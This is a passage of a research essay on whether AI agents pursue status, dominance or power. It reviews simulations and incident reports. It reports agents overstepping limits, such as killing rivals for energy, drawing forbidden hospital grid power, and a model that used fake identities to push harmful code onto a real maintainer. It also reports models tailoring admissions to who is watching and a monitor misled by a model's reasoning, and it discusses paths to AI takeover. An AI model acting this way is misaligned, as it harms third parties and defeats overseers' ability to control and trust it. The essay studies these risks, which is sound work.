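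Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents kept a flattering tone through six changes to the site's rules, and they attribute this to the underlying models. The finding fits the idea that post-training rewards agreeable behaviour, which could explain the tone even if the agents don't want anyone's respect.

### What a controlled experiment could add

On present evidence, approval on Moltbook is correlated with attention and perhaps with more posting, which resembles prestige much more than dominance. The evidence that any agent wants rank is weak. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026) notes that researchers can't tell from public posts how much an agent's actions come from its own decisions rather than a user's prompts.

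Researchers could avoid this problem by running a private copy of such a site, with agents whose instructions they know, and giving out early upvotes at random. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on a human platform, where a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

The feed would rank posts by score in half of the communities and show them in random order in the other half, making every post there equally easy to find. If the lucky agents gained followers only where the feed ranked posts, visibility would be the cause. If they also gained followers where the order was random, the other agents would be treating votes as a sign of whom to follow, as people do with prestige. The researchers could then publish each agent's record of correct answers to see whether the others switched to following the more accurate agents.

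Researchers could use the same site to test whether agents post more after receiving random upvotes. If they do, approval affects their behaviour. To find out whether the agents want rank for its own sake, the researchers would have to make karma useless and give the agents other work, as in the test with the "Senior Analyst" title. If an agent then kept neglecting its work to collect karma without being told to, that would be much better evidence of a status motive than anything yet found on Moltbook.

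## Whether scarcity and rivalry make AI agents coercive

Agents have more chances to coerce one another in simulated worlds than on Moltbook, because in those worlds food or energy can run short and one agent can rob or kill another. If models have learned from people when to use dominance, agents in these worlds should make more threats under the conditions that favour dominance in people.

However, an agent that kills another for its energy gains resources but no rank, because no other agent defers to it out of fear. Most of these simulations recorded killing, hoarding or free-riding, and few recorded threats.

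### Two starving agents

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for food on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 from a food source. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could send messages, share energy, or "attack and kill" a nearby agent to take its energy. The prompt gave these rules but no goal.

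In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In half the trials, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the share of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

| Model | Attack | Gift | Attack, "game" prompt | Gift, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
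| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, since the attacks mostly stopped when a sentence added to the prompt called the situation a game. But the published averages and standard deviations imply only six trials per condition. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap as large as five attacks in six trials versus one in six would still occur about 8% of the time. Even if the effect is real, text prediction could also explain it.

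The researchers didn't run the same two-agent test with plenty of food, so the experiment can't show that scarcity caused the attacks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked other agents in a larger simulation that did have food, so starvation wasn't necessary for attacks to occur.

The attacks weren't attempts at dominance either. Before one attack, an agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The agent demanded nothing, so its victim had no chance to comply.

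*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation that varied scarcity. Sixteen agents shared a small grid with a fixed number of food sources, and the researchers raised the amount of resources each agent needed to survive each turn.

| Survival cost per turn | Attacks | Trades | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 76 and 85 | 11 and 12 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 2 |
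| 5 | 61 | 29 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 1 |

Attacks became rarer as conditions got harsher, the opposite of what one would expect if scarcity made agents aggressive. When the cost reached 15, the game lasted only five turns, and agents spent two-thirds of their actions moving. However, the attack counts are totals, not rates per living agent, so they may have fallen because agents died sooner in the harsher runs, leaving fewer to attack or be attacked. All the runs also used the same random seed, so this is weak evidence.

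### Taking electricity from hospitals

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether agents would harm people to stay alive. Four copies of a model had to last 13 turns, which took 12.5 units of energy each. They could draw from a shared battery, give energy to one another, or tap a city grid for 10 units at a time. The prompt forbade using the grid because it powered homes and hospitals, and called doing so "a major ethical violation."

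The researchers tested 11 models at three levels of resources, with ten runs each. In the scarce condition, each agent started with 10 units, and the battery held another 10. All four could survive by drawing 2.5 units each. In the other two conditions, each agent started with 15 or 30 units and needed no more. The table shows the average number of forbidden taps per run for seven of the models.

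| Model | Start with 30 | Start with 15 | Start with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that scarcity makes many models behave less ethically, and five of the 11 changed their behaviour significantly with the level of resources. But the agents didn't need most of the taps to survive. In the scarce condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash's four agents were 10 units short in total, yet they took about 360 from the grid. Most of the increase in their taps came between the 30-unit and 15-unit starting conditions, and 15 units was still enough for them to survive.

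The prompt probably contributed to this by giving each agent the primary goal of surviving "by maintaining your personal power". "Personal power" meant the agent's energy supply, not influence over others, but an agent could easily take the goal as an order to keep that supply high. In one log, an agent with 16 units and at most nine turns left described its supply as "dangerously low".

Taking forbidden energy that the task doesn't require fits the definition of power-seeking, but the researchers had partly instructed the agents to do it. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because Claude 3.5 Haiku received the same prompt and almost never took energy from the grid, even though only 45% of its agents survived in the scarce condition.

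The simulation didn't test dominance, because agents couldn't attack one another and the hospitals had no way to respond. Agents could easily help others by giving them energy, but they rarely did, and no model averaged more than 1.6 gifts per run.

### A town where agents value power

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, gave agents more ways to treat one another well or badly. Twenty-five agents, all running on GPT-4o, lived in a town with three factories. Each needed about 1 unit of cash a day and started with 7 to 9. Agents could work, explore, send gifts, form alliances or attack. A successful attack removed the victim from the town and gave the attacker all its cash, with this probability:

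chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(attacker's cash − victim's cash)</sup>)

An agent with 8 units that attacks one with 6 succeeds 88% of the time and gains 5.3 units on average, enough to live on for about five days. Even the poorer agent would gain 0.95 units on average by attacking the richer one, because a failed attacker loses nothing. In the Hawk-Dove game, everyone would play Hawk if losing a fight carried no penalty.

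Yet the agents mostly cooperated when Zhang and colleagues gave them no particular values. The researchers had GPT-5 count seven kinds of behaviour in the logs. Of the acts it counted as cooperation or betrayal, about 90% were cooperation. So GPT-4o doesn't always become ruthless when the rules reward it, although it attacked in most trials of the two-agent starvation test.

The researchers then added a short prompt to some or all of the agents, telling them to embrace or reject one of ten human values. The prompt for power told agents to "pursue authority, dominance, and influence". When every agent received it, cooperation fell to about 70% of those acts. GPT-5 counted several behaviours separately:

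- Power-seeking rose most under the power prompt. The more agents had this prompt, the more betrayal and deception there was as well (both correlations were 0.87).
- Cooperation also tended to rise with the power prompt (0.67), perhaps because ambitious agents sought allies. One agent invited another to join an attack on a third, then attacked the agent it had invited.
- Sycophancy rose with a prompt to value benevolence (0.79). In one example, an agent short of cash told another, "Your strength inspires me," and proposed an alliance.
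- Self-preservation is hard to separate from power-seeking. The published examples of both are attacks for cash, and they differ mainly in the reason the agent gave.

Sycophancy looks like the way people flatter the powerful, whether out of admiration or fear. Its link with benevolence suggests that friendliness explains it better than fear does.

In one exchange that comes close to dominance, an agent threatened another to get its resources and attacked when the other refused. But the instructions for writing messages listed "Threats or warnings" as an option, and every prompt ended with an order in capital letters not to act out of character. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can play a domineering character when asked to, but it doesn't show that the model has a status motive. The researchers also kept scarcity constant, so they didn't test whether it makes agents more coercive.

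### When users copy the most successful agents

Agents can also harm a group without attacking anyone. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games. In half of the prompts, the researchers asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half they asked for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The models then turned their strategies into code so that hundreds of agents could play.

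In the public goods game, each player has 1 point per round to keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and splits them equally among the players. A contributor gets back 0.5 of their own point in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so they lose 0.5 in the small group and 0.97 in the large one. Strategies from the selfish prompts contributed less often than those from the collective prompts, at 9% against 67% of the time for GPT-5.4 Mini and 14% against 39% for Gemini.

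The researchers also simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and one of the two attitudes. Every user repeatedly compared results with another user picked at random and might copy that user's choice. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had done equally well and at most 73% if the other had done better. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible group outcome) to 100% (the best).

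| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Using a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, most users ended up with selfish agents, and everyone did badly. In the public goods game, this is at least partly because free-riding earns a higher payoff in a larger group. The models' own tendencies mattered too, since GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies took over in two of the three games.

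The agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate, so none could gain rank through threats or respect. The users, however, copied those who succeeded. This resembles prestige, and it spread selfish behaviour. Whether such copying helps a group depends on what makes people successful in it.

### Threats in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recorded threats directly and published the prompts, code and results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, so a model could bluff. The models also remembered when an opponent had gone much further than it had announced, so each side could gain a reputation.

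Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides had credible reputations, the conflict sped up. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced their level of violence. The models were evidently willing to threaten, but their threats mostly failed to produce the fearful compliance that dominance requires.

Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine didn't. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. Claude won every game without a deadline but only 33% of those with one. According to Payne, one model seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose.

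Escalating under a deadline resembles how people with insecure rank turn to dominance. But a deadline also leaves less time for retaliation, so a program that only calculated its payoffs might escalate too. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not have caused the whole difference. Every game was a crisis between enemies, so we can't tell whether the models would have made fewer threats to an ally.

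### Authority and competition

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulates agents that share a resource with a more powerful agent. In runs where the group lasted to the end, a "boss" took only slightly more than its subordinates. In a version with a "king" and misrepresented information, the dominant agent's behaviour often led to collapse, even though the models could do the required reasoning. These results show how much agents took, but not whether they threatened anyone.

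In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use up their means of survival whenever they generate text, and they recommend actions to one another. In the competitive setting, some of these recommendations were self-serving. Such advice works only if other agents trust it, so an agent that gives it exploits something closer to prestige than to fear.

### How the results compare with the human pattern

The table compares these results with the conditions that favour dominance or prestige in people.

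| Condition | Verdict for AI agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Should increase threats** | | |
| The prize matters more because resources are scarce | Contradicted, weakly | Attacks fell as survival became more costly |
| A failed threat costs little | Untested | Failed attacks in the town were always free |
| The wording suggests a zero-sum contest | Untested | The "game" sentence didn't say that one side had to lose |
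| The other party can't leave | Untested | No simulation compared agents that could leave with agents that couldn't |
| The group has no norm against threats or can't punish them | Untested | No simulation varied this |
| The agent's own position is insecure | Supported, weakly | One model escalated when a deadline threatened defeat |
| The agent controls others' rewards | Untested | The boss took slightly more, but this wasn't a measure of threats |
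| The other party belongs to a rival group | Untested | Payne's games were all between rivals |
| **Should favour skill and help** | | |
| Others can check who is skilled and choose whom to follow | Untested | No simulation varied this |
| The agent expects to deal with the others again | Supported, weakly | The same model was more passive without a deadline |

Both "supported" verdicts rely on Payne's deadlines, so they aren't independent. Scarcity increased forbidden taps in some models, but the taps weren't threats against another agent. Most of the human pattern therefore remains untested, and the evidence that scarcity makes agents coercive is weak.

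### Stories, tests and payoffs

The attacks that did occur may have little to do with rank. A model's training text probably includes many stories in which starving people fight over the last of the food, and a prompt about dying agents could lead the model to continue such a story. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) warn in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that particular games may appear more often in one model's training text than in another's.

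Changes in wording support this explanation. Mohammadi and Yavari added a few lines saying that agents feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after sharing energy. In the scarce condition, this cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps from 36.0 per run to 8.5, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Researchers could test the explanation further by keeping the rules of the starvation test but replacing the hungry agents with two backup programs that can delete each other to gain storage space. If the attacks stop, the survival story probably caused them.

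A model might also recognise that it is being tested, and could then behave well because it expects to be graded or attack freely because nobody real will get hurt. With the "game" sentence, which made the artificial setting explicit, GPT-4o attacked less and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't change. Researchers could compare these results with the same choice in an ordinary-looking job, such as one where two coding agents share a server, and check whether each agent's reasoning mentions a test.

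Payoffs can explain some attacks without any human influence, as the Chicken Coop agents showed. In the starvation test, killing the other agent could roughly double the attacker's remaining life. But the prompt contained no instruction to value survival, so that goal had to come from the model. Payoffs also can't explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts, which shortened its own life. Running a simple payoff-calculating program under the same rules would show which choices payoffs alone can explain.

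Studies of agents over many generations also need a comparison without selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, the most successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised their successors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that strategies might have drifted in one direction even without this selection, and adds a neutral condition to check. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares scarcity with abundance, which the two-agent starvation test did not.

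To study dominance itself, researchers would need to let an agent make a demand, such as "Give me 5 units or I'll take 10." The target must be able to survive an attack, so that researchers can see whether it complies and whether it gives way more readily next time. They could vary whether food is scarce, whether the target can leave, and whether the prompt calls the other agent a rival or a colleague, which makes eight conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in threats from 50% to 30% between two conditions, they would need about 90 trials per condition, or 720 in total.

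In this test, payoffs can't explain any effect of the words "rival" and "colleague". If these words change how often the agent makes threats, they should still do so when the researchers replace the starving agents with backup programs.

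## Whether status motives would lead AI systems to seek power

None of the experiments described so far shows a language model pursuing rank for its own sake. A future model might still do so, and the argument that this would be dangerous has four premises:

1. Training can give a model a lasting status motive.
2. Pursuing rank brings control over others.
3. The motive can outweigh the model's instructions and human oversight.
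4. A capable enough model could then gain dangerous power.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. But an AI system could also seek power without caring about rank, and the best-known arguments about power-seeking concern that possibility.

### Power as a means to other goals

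In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources. Even a chess program could win more games with more computers, and it can't win any if someone switches it off. Power is instrumental in such cases, meaning the system seeks it as a means to something else.

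Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measured an agent's power in a situation by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can enter a room with one possible outcome or a corridor that leads to three others. If all four outcomes have random values, the corridor, which keeps more options open, is the better choice for three-quarters of possible goals. Similarly, if being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leads to 99, staying on is the better choice for 99% of goals.

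The proof covers agents that always make the best possible choice, and developers don't pick goals at random. An assistant whose only goal is to summarise a report gains nothing from a hundred extra computers. The argument is stronger for agents with long, difficult tasks, because more resources would help them.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by giving a probability to each of six steps, assuming the earlier ones:

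| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe versions seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

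Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. No step requires a status motive.

A status motive increases the number of models that seek power only if some of the models it affects wouldn't have sought power anyway. For example, out of 100 future models, 20 might seek power to achieve other goals, and ten might seek it because they want rank. If eight of those ten are already among the 20, the status motive adds only two power-seeking models. It could also make the other eight more dangerous, if wanting rank changes how they behave.

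### What a status motive would add

Suppose two agents share 100 hours of computing time. If their tasks need 40 and 50 hours, both can finish. But if each wants at least 10 hours more than the other, they want:

A's hours ≥ B's hours + 10

B's hours ≥ A's hours + 10

Adding these together gives 0 ≥ 20, which is impossible. More resources can end a shortage, but doubling the computing time wouldn't help here because the agents can't both be ahead of each other.

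Wanting rank can also make it worthwhile to harm others at one's own expense. Suppose agent A can disrupt B's work, which costs both of them time:

| | A's hours | B's hours | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A disrupts B | 45 | 30 | 15 |

An agent that only wants computing time leaves another agent, B, alone, while one that wants to be ahead gives up five hours of its own time to gain a 15-hour lead over B. Even first place may not satisfy the second agent, since others can catch up.

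The contrast has exceptions. An agent that wants to be as certain as possible of finishing a task may also never have enough resources, because another backup always reduces the risk of failure a little. And an agent with a mild status motive might be content with a title that gives it no control.

A status motive could also make an agent resist losing its position. Suppose a company wants to replace its scheduling agent with a better one. If the old agent only wants good schedules, and has seen that the new agent makes better ones, it has no reason to object. If it wants to be the one others consult, it has a reason to object. Omohundro's argument predicts that an agent will resist changes that get in the way of its goal, whereas a status motive would lead it to resist even changes that serve that goal.

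### Whether training can produce a lasting status motive

Barkett's *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* compares status-seeking to goal misgeneralization, in which a program learns a goal that matches its reward in training but not afterwards. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Similarly, an agent rewarded whenever others adopted its plans might learn to seek followers rather than good plans.

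One objection is that most of a language model's training tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving an equation, don't involve rank, so training would rarely reward a tendency to pursue it. This objection would be weaker if developers trained agents mostly in teams, where influence over the others often helps an agent succeed.

Some training methods already compare answers with one another. In group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a score:

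score = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Rewarding answers for beating the average doesn't train the model to compete. The same model writes all the answers, each without seeing the others, so it gets no practice at undermining a rival.

Models can imitate the many ambitious characters in human text, but an ambition that comes from a prompt may disappear when the prompt changes. A lasting desire for status is plausible, since reward can produce lasting goals that developers didn't intend. But nobody has shown that reward has produced this desire in a language model. Evidence for it could include an agent that keeps giving up resources for a useless title across unrelated tasks.

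### Whether rank brings control over others

Rank doesn't always bring power. A chatbot could be the world's most admired chess coach and control nothing outside chess. How far its influence extends depends partly on whether it gained rank by being feared or respected.

#### Dominance

An agent that gains rank by dominance has some control from the start, but its threats give people a reason to resist. Anthropic describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to coerce him into accepting it. This is a clear attempt at dominance outside a simulation, and it drew a lot of publicity. It doesn't show that the agent wanted rank, since wanting the code accepted is enough to explain the attack.

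Zeng and colleagues cite research that describes coercion as a "relatively precarious strategy" for gaining power among people. An AI system has further weaknesses, because someone can revoke its passwords or switch it off. However, an agent that threatened people privately could avoid a public reaction for some time, because only its victims would know about the threats, and blackmail relies on their silence. Zeng and colleagues similarly argue that people had to coerce others more subtly once communities began to punish open aggression.

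#### Prestige

Zeng and colleagues describe two ways prestige can turn into coercive control, though it seems safer than dominance because others grant it freely and can withdraw it. A respected leader can turn loyal followers against outsiders or disloyal members. In societies with legally protected property and promotion by merit, prestige can also bring wealth and official posts, which let a person reward some people and punish others.

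An invented example shows how few followers this might take. A cooperative with 100 members votes on whether its AI adviser should control the budget. Members who trust the adviser vote yes, as it recommends, and each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no. The proposal needs 51 votes:

| Members who follow the adviser | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 10 | 83% |
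| 20 | 98% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% |

Thirty loyal followers are enough because the other votes largely cancel out. If the other 70 members each had only a 30% chance of voting yes, the proposal would still pass slightly more than half the time. Once the adviser controls the budget, it can cut funding for anyone who objects. It has then moved from prestige to dominance, even if its followers still admire it.

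Members could prevent this by keeping the power to reverse the decision and by checking the adviser's advice against other sources. These safeguards may weaken as trust grows. If the adviser is right for years, the cooperative may stop employing anyone who could replace it, which would make the adviser hard to dismiss.

An agent can also gain respect it doesn't deserve. A flattering adviser may seem wiser than one that points out mistakes, and an agent that hides its failures will look more skilled than it is. If it deceives people about its skill, they defer to it without fear, but on false information.

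#### Influence through persuasion

AI systems can already influence people without threatening them. For example, a conversation with a chatbot can shift someone's political opinions.

This supports the premise that an AI system could gain influence without being feared, but persuasion isn't the same as prestige. Someone might accept a good argument from a chatbot without trusting its judgement on anything else. Prestige would require people to return for its advice and give weight to its opinions even without hearing its reasons. And if a chatbot persuades people because its prompt told it to, its success isn't evidence of a status motive.

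### Whether the motive could outweigh instructions and oversight

Barkett warns that "status-conscious models may resist interventions that threaten their perceived standing", putting their own position ahead of human benefit. For example, a model might hide mistakes to avoid being demoted, or argue against a correction that makes it look less capable.

Barkett's film review experiment did not test this hypothesis, since no model in it could lose its rank or resist a correction. Some other evidence points against resistance in general. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would undermine research and found no confirmed case of sabotage. That doesn't rule out a model that cooperates until someone threatens its position.

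However, other motives have led AI systems to disobey instructions. The best-documented case happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind Souly's study.

#### Fake supporters for a code change

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

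In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

This conduct was closer to faking prestige than to seeking dominance. People often take others' approval as a sign of quality, and the fake accounts supplied approval that no real developer had given. But the agent needed the approval to reach the protected data, so wanting to finish the task is enough to explain what it did.

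Two other details favour that explanation. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent considered continuing under a new identity. Doing so would have given up any standing the old identity had earned among developers, which would be a loss to an agent that wanted status but not to one that only wanted the code accepted. An agent also left accounts and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. Such help can earn prestige, but it is an odd choice for an agent trying to outrank its rivals.

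UK AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes acted this way even when their instructions were correct.

#### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, starting from the agent's summary of its work just before it submitted the harmful code. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the agent continue or asked it about the situation.

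With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But with 16 clarifications, it kept attacking in all 25 runs when it continued the task. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. This isn't quite the same as disobeying an order, because instructions usually come from a user or developer rather than from an agent's own summary.

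Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but many human developers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and think the model was probably motivated to complete its assigned task, though they acknowledge that motives are hard to analyse.

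According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from early points. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays that started with the attack already under way, the model stopped by itself only 2% of the time, or 5% when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum develops, which could explain why the clarifications had so little effect in the institute's replays, which also began late.

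To help test for a status motive, researchers could run another replay and give the agent the protected data while it was still trying to win over the maintainer. If it stopped, it had wanted the maintainer's approval for the sake of the task. If it went on defending its false identities' reputation, it might care about standing, or it might just be finishing what it had started. To tell these apart, the researchers could interrupt other runs during an unfinished step unrelated to reputation, such as copying a file.

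The incident supports only part of the premise, that a model's drive to finish a task can outweigh clear evidence that the model is harming someone. It doesn't show that a desire for rank could do the same. If a model acquired such a desire, though, training against it might fail in similar ways.

#### Answers that depend on the audience

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

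One of its findings resembles concern for reputation. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about one of these incidents, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. People protect their prestige in the same way. But a model could also learn to do this without caring what anyone thinks of it, if admissions of harm received low ratings.

The assessment also shows that a model can mislead an overseer without intending to gain standing with it. Anthropic tested a monitor, an AI system that checks a model's reasoning for dangerous behaviour. The monitor would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A monitor that trusts a model's account of its own conduct gives that model unearned influence. Other safeguards, which Anthropic had switched off for the test, would have blocked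 the attack.

### What developers' risk ratings cover

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and the results of safety tests. These tests look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what developers or users intend, whatever its motive.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions and tried to hide some of them. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing hidden goals. That assessment is some evidence against a hidden desire for rank.

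The system card for Mythos 5 was less successful at predicting the model's behaviour. Anthropic described its conduct in tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Järviniemi and colleagues later placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
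| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The real gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs and might have attacked later. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model concluded that the researchers' system was making up the results of the model's actions.

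Newer Claude models did much better, but they also suspected more often that the challenge was a test of their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs.

The same problem would affect any test for a status motive. People who want prestige often hide that desire because others respect them less for it. A model that wanted its developers' approval would have a similar reason to look modest whenever it thought they were watching.

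In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and cited the recent incidents as the reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that testers have missed. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

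Although these ratings don't measure whether a model wants rank, they suggest that a widespread, powerful status motive is unlikely in the models they cover. A weaker motive, or one that appears only when a model has rivals, would be easier to miss.

### Whether a capable model could gain dangerous power

The attempt in the July incident failed because a person examined the code and rejected it. UK AISI writes that several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance, not by a technical barrier. More capable models may be harder to stop. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack in the simulated challenges, they mainly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account. The other five models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the rules.

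Many people and institutions can act together to restrain a single agent that seeks power. Humans have restrained bullies in this way, a practice called leveling. It should work best against an AI system that makes open threats, since its victims can see that they face the same danger. It would work less well against a system that people admire, because its supporters may defend it and those who want to restrain it may look ungrateful or jealous.

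A widely used model could also have influence in many places at once. Barkett points out that human hierarchies take time to form, whereas a language model interacts across millions of contexts simultaneously. If a million people each gave slightly more weight to the same model's opinion, the model could shape elections or markets without holding any office.

Whether copies of a model would use this influence together depends partly on what they wanted. If each copy wanted rank for itself, the others would be its rivals, and it might expose their misconduct to get ahead, which could make a joint takeover less likely. If the copies instead wanted their model as a whole to outrank people or other models, they would already be a large coalition.

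There is a little evidence on whether AI agents cooperate with one another, but none on how status motives affect this. Anthropic found no coordination in the four incidents it assessed, but in the AISI test, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. Researchers could study the effect of status motives in a simulation by offering each copy of a model a promotion for reporting another copy's rule-breaking, and comparing this with an equally large reward unrelated to rank, such as extra computing time for its task. If copies reported one another more often for the promotion, even when it gave them no new powers, a desire for rank would be making them less cooperative.
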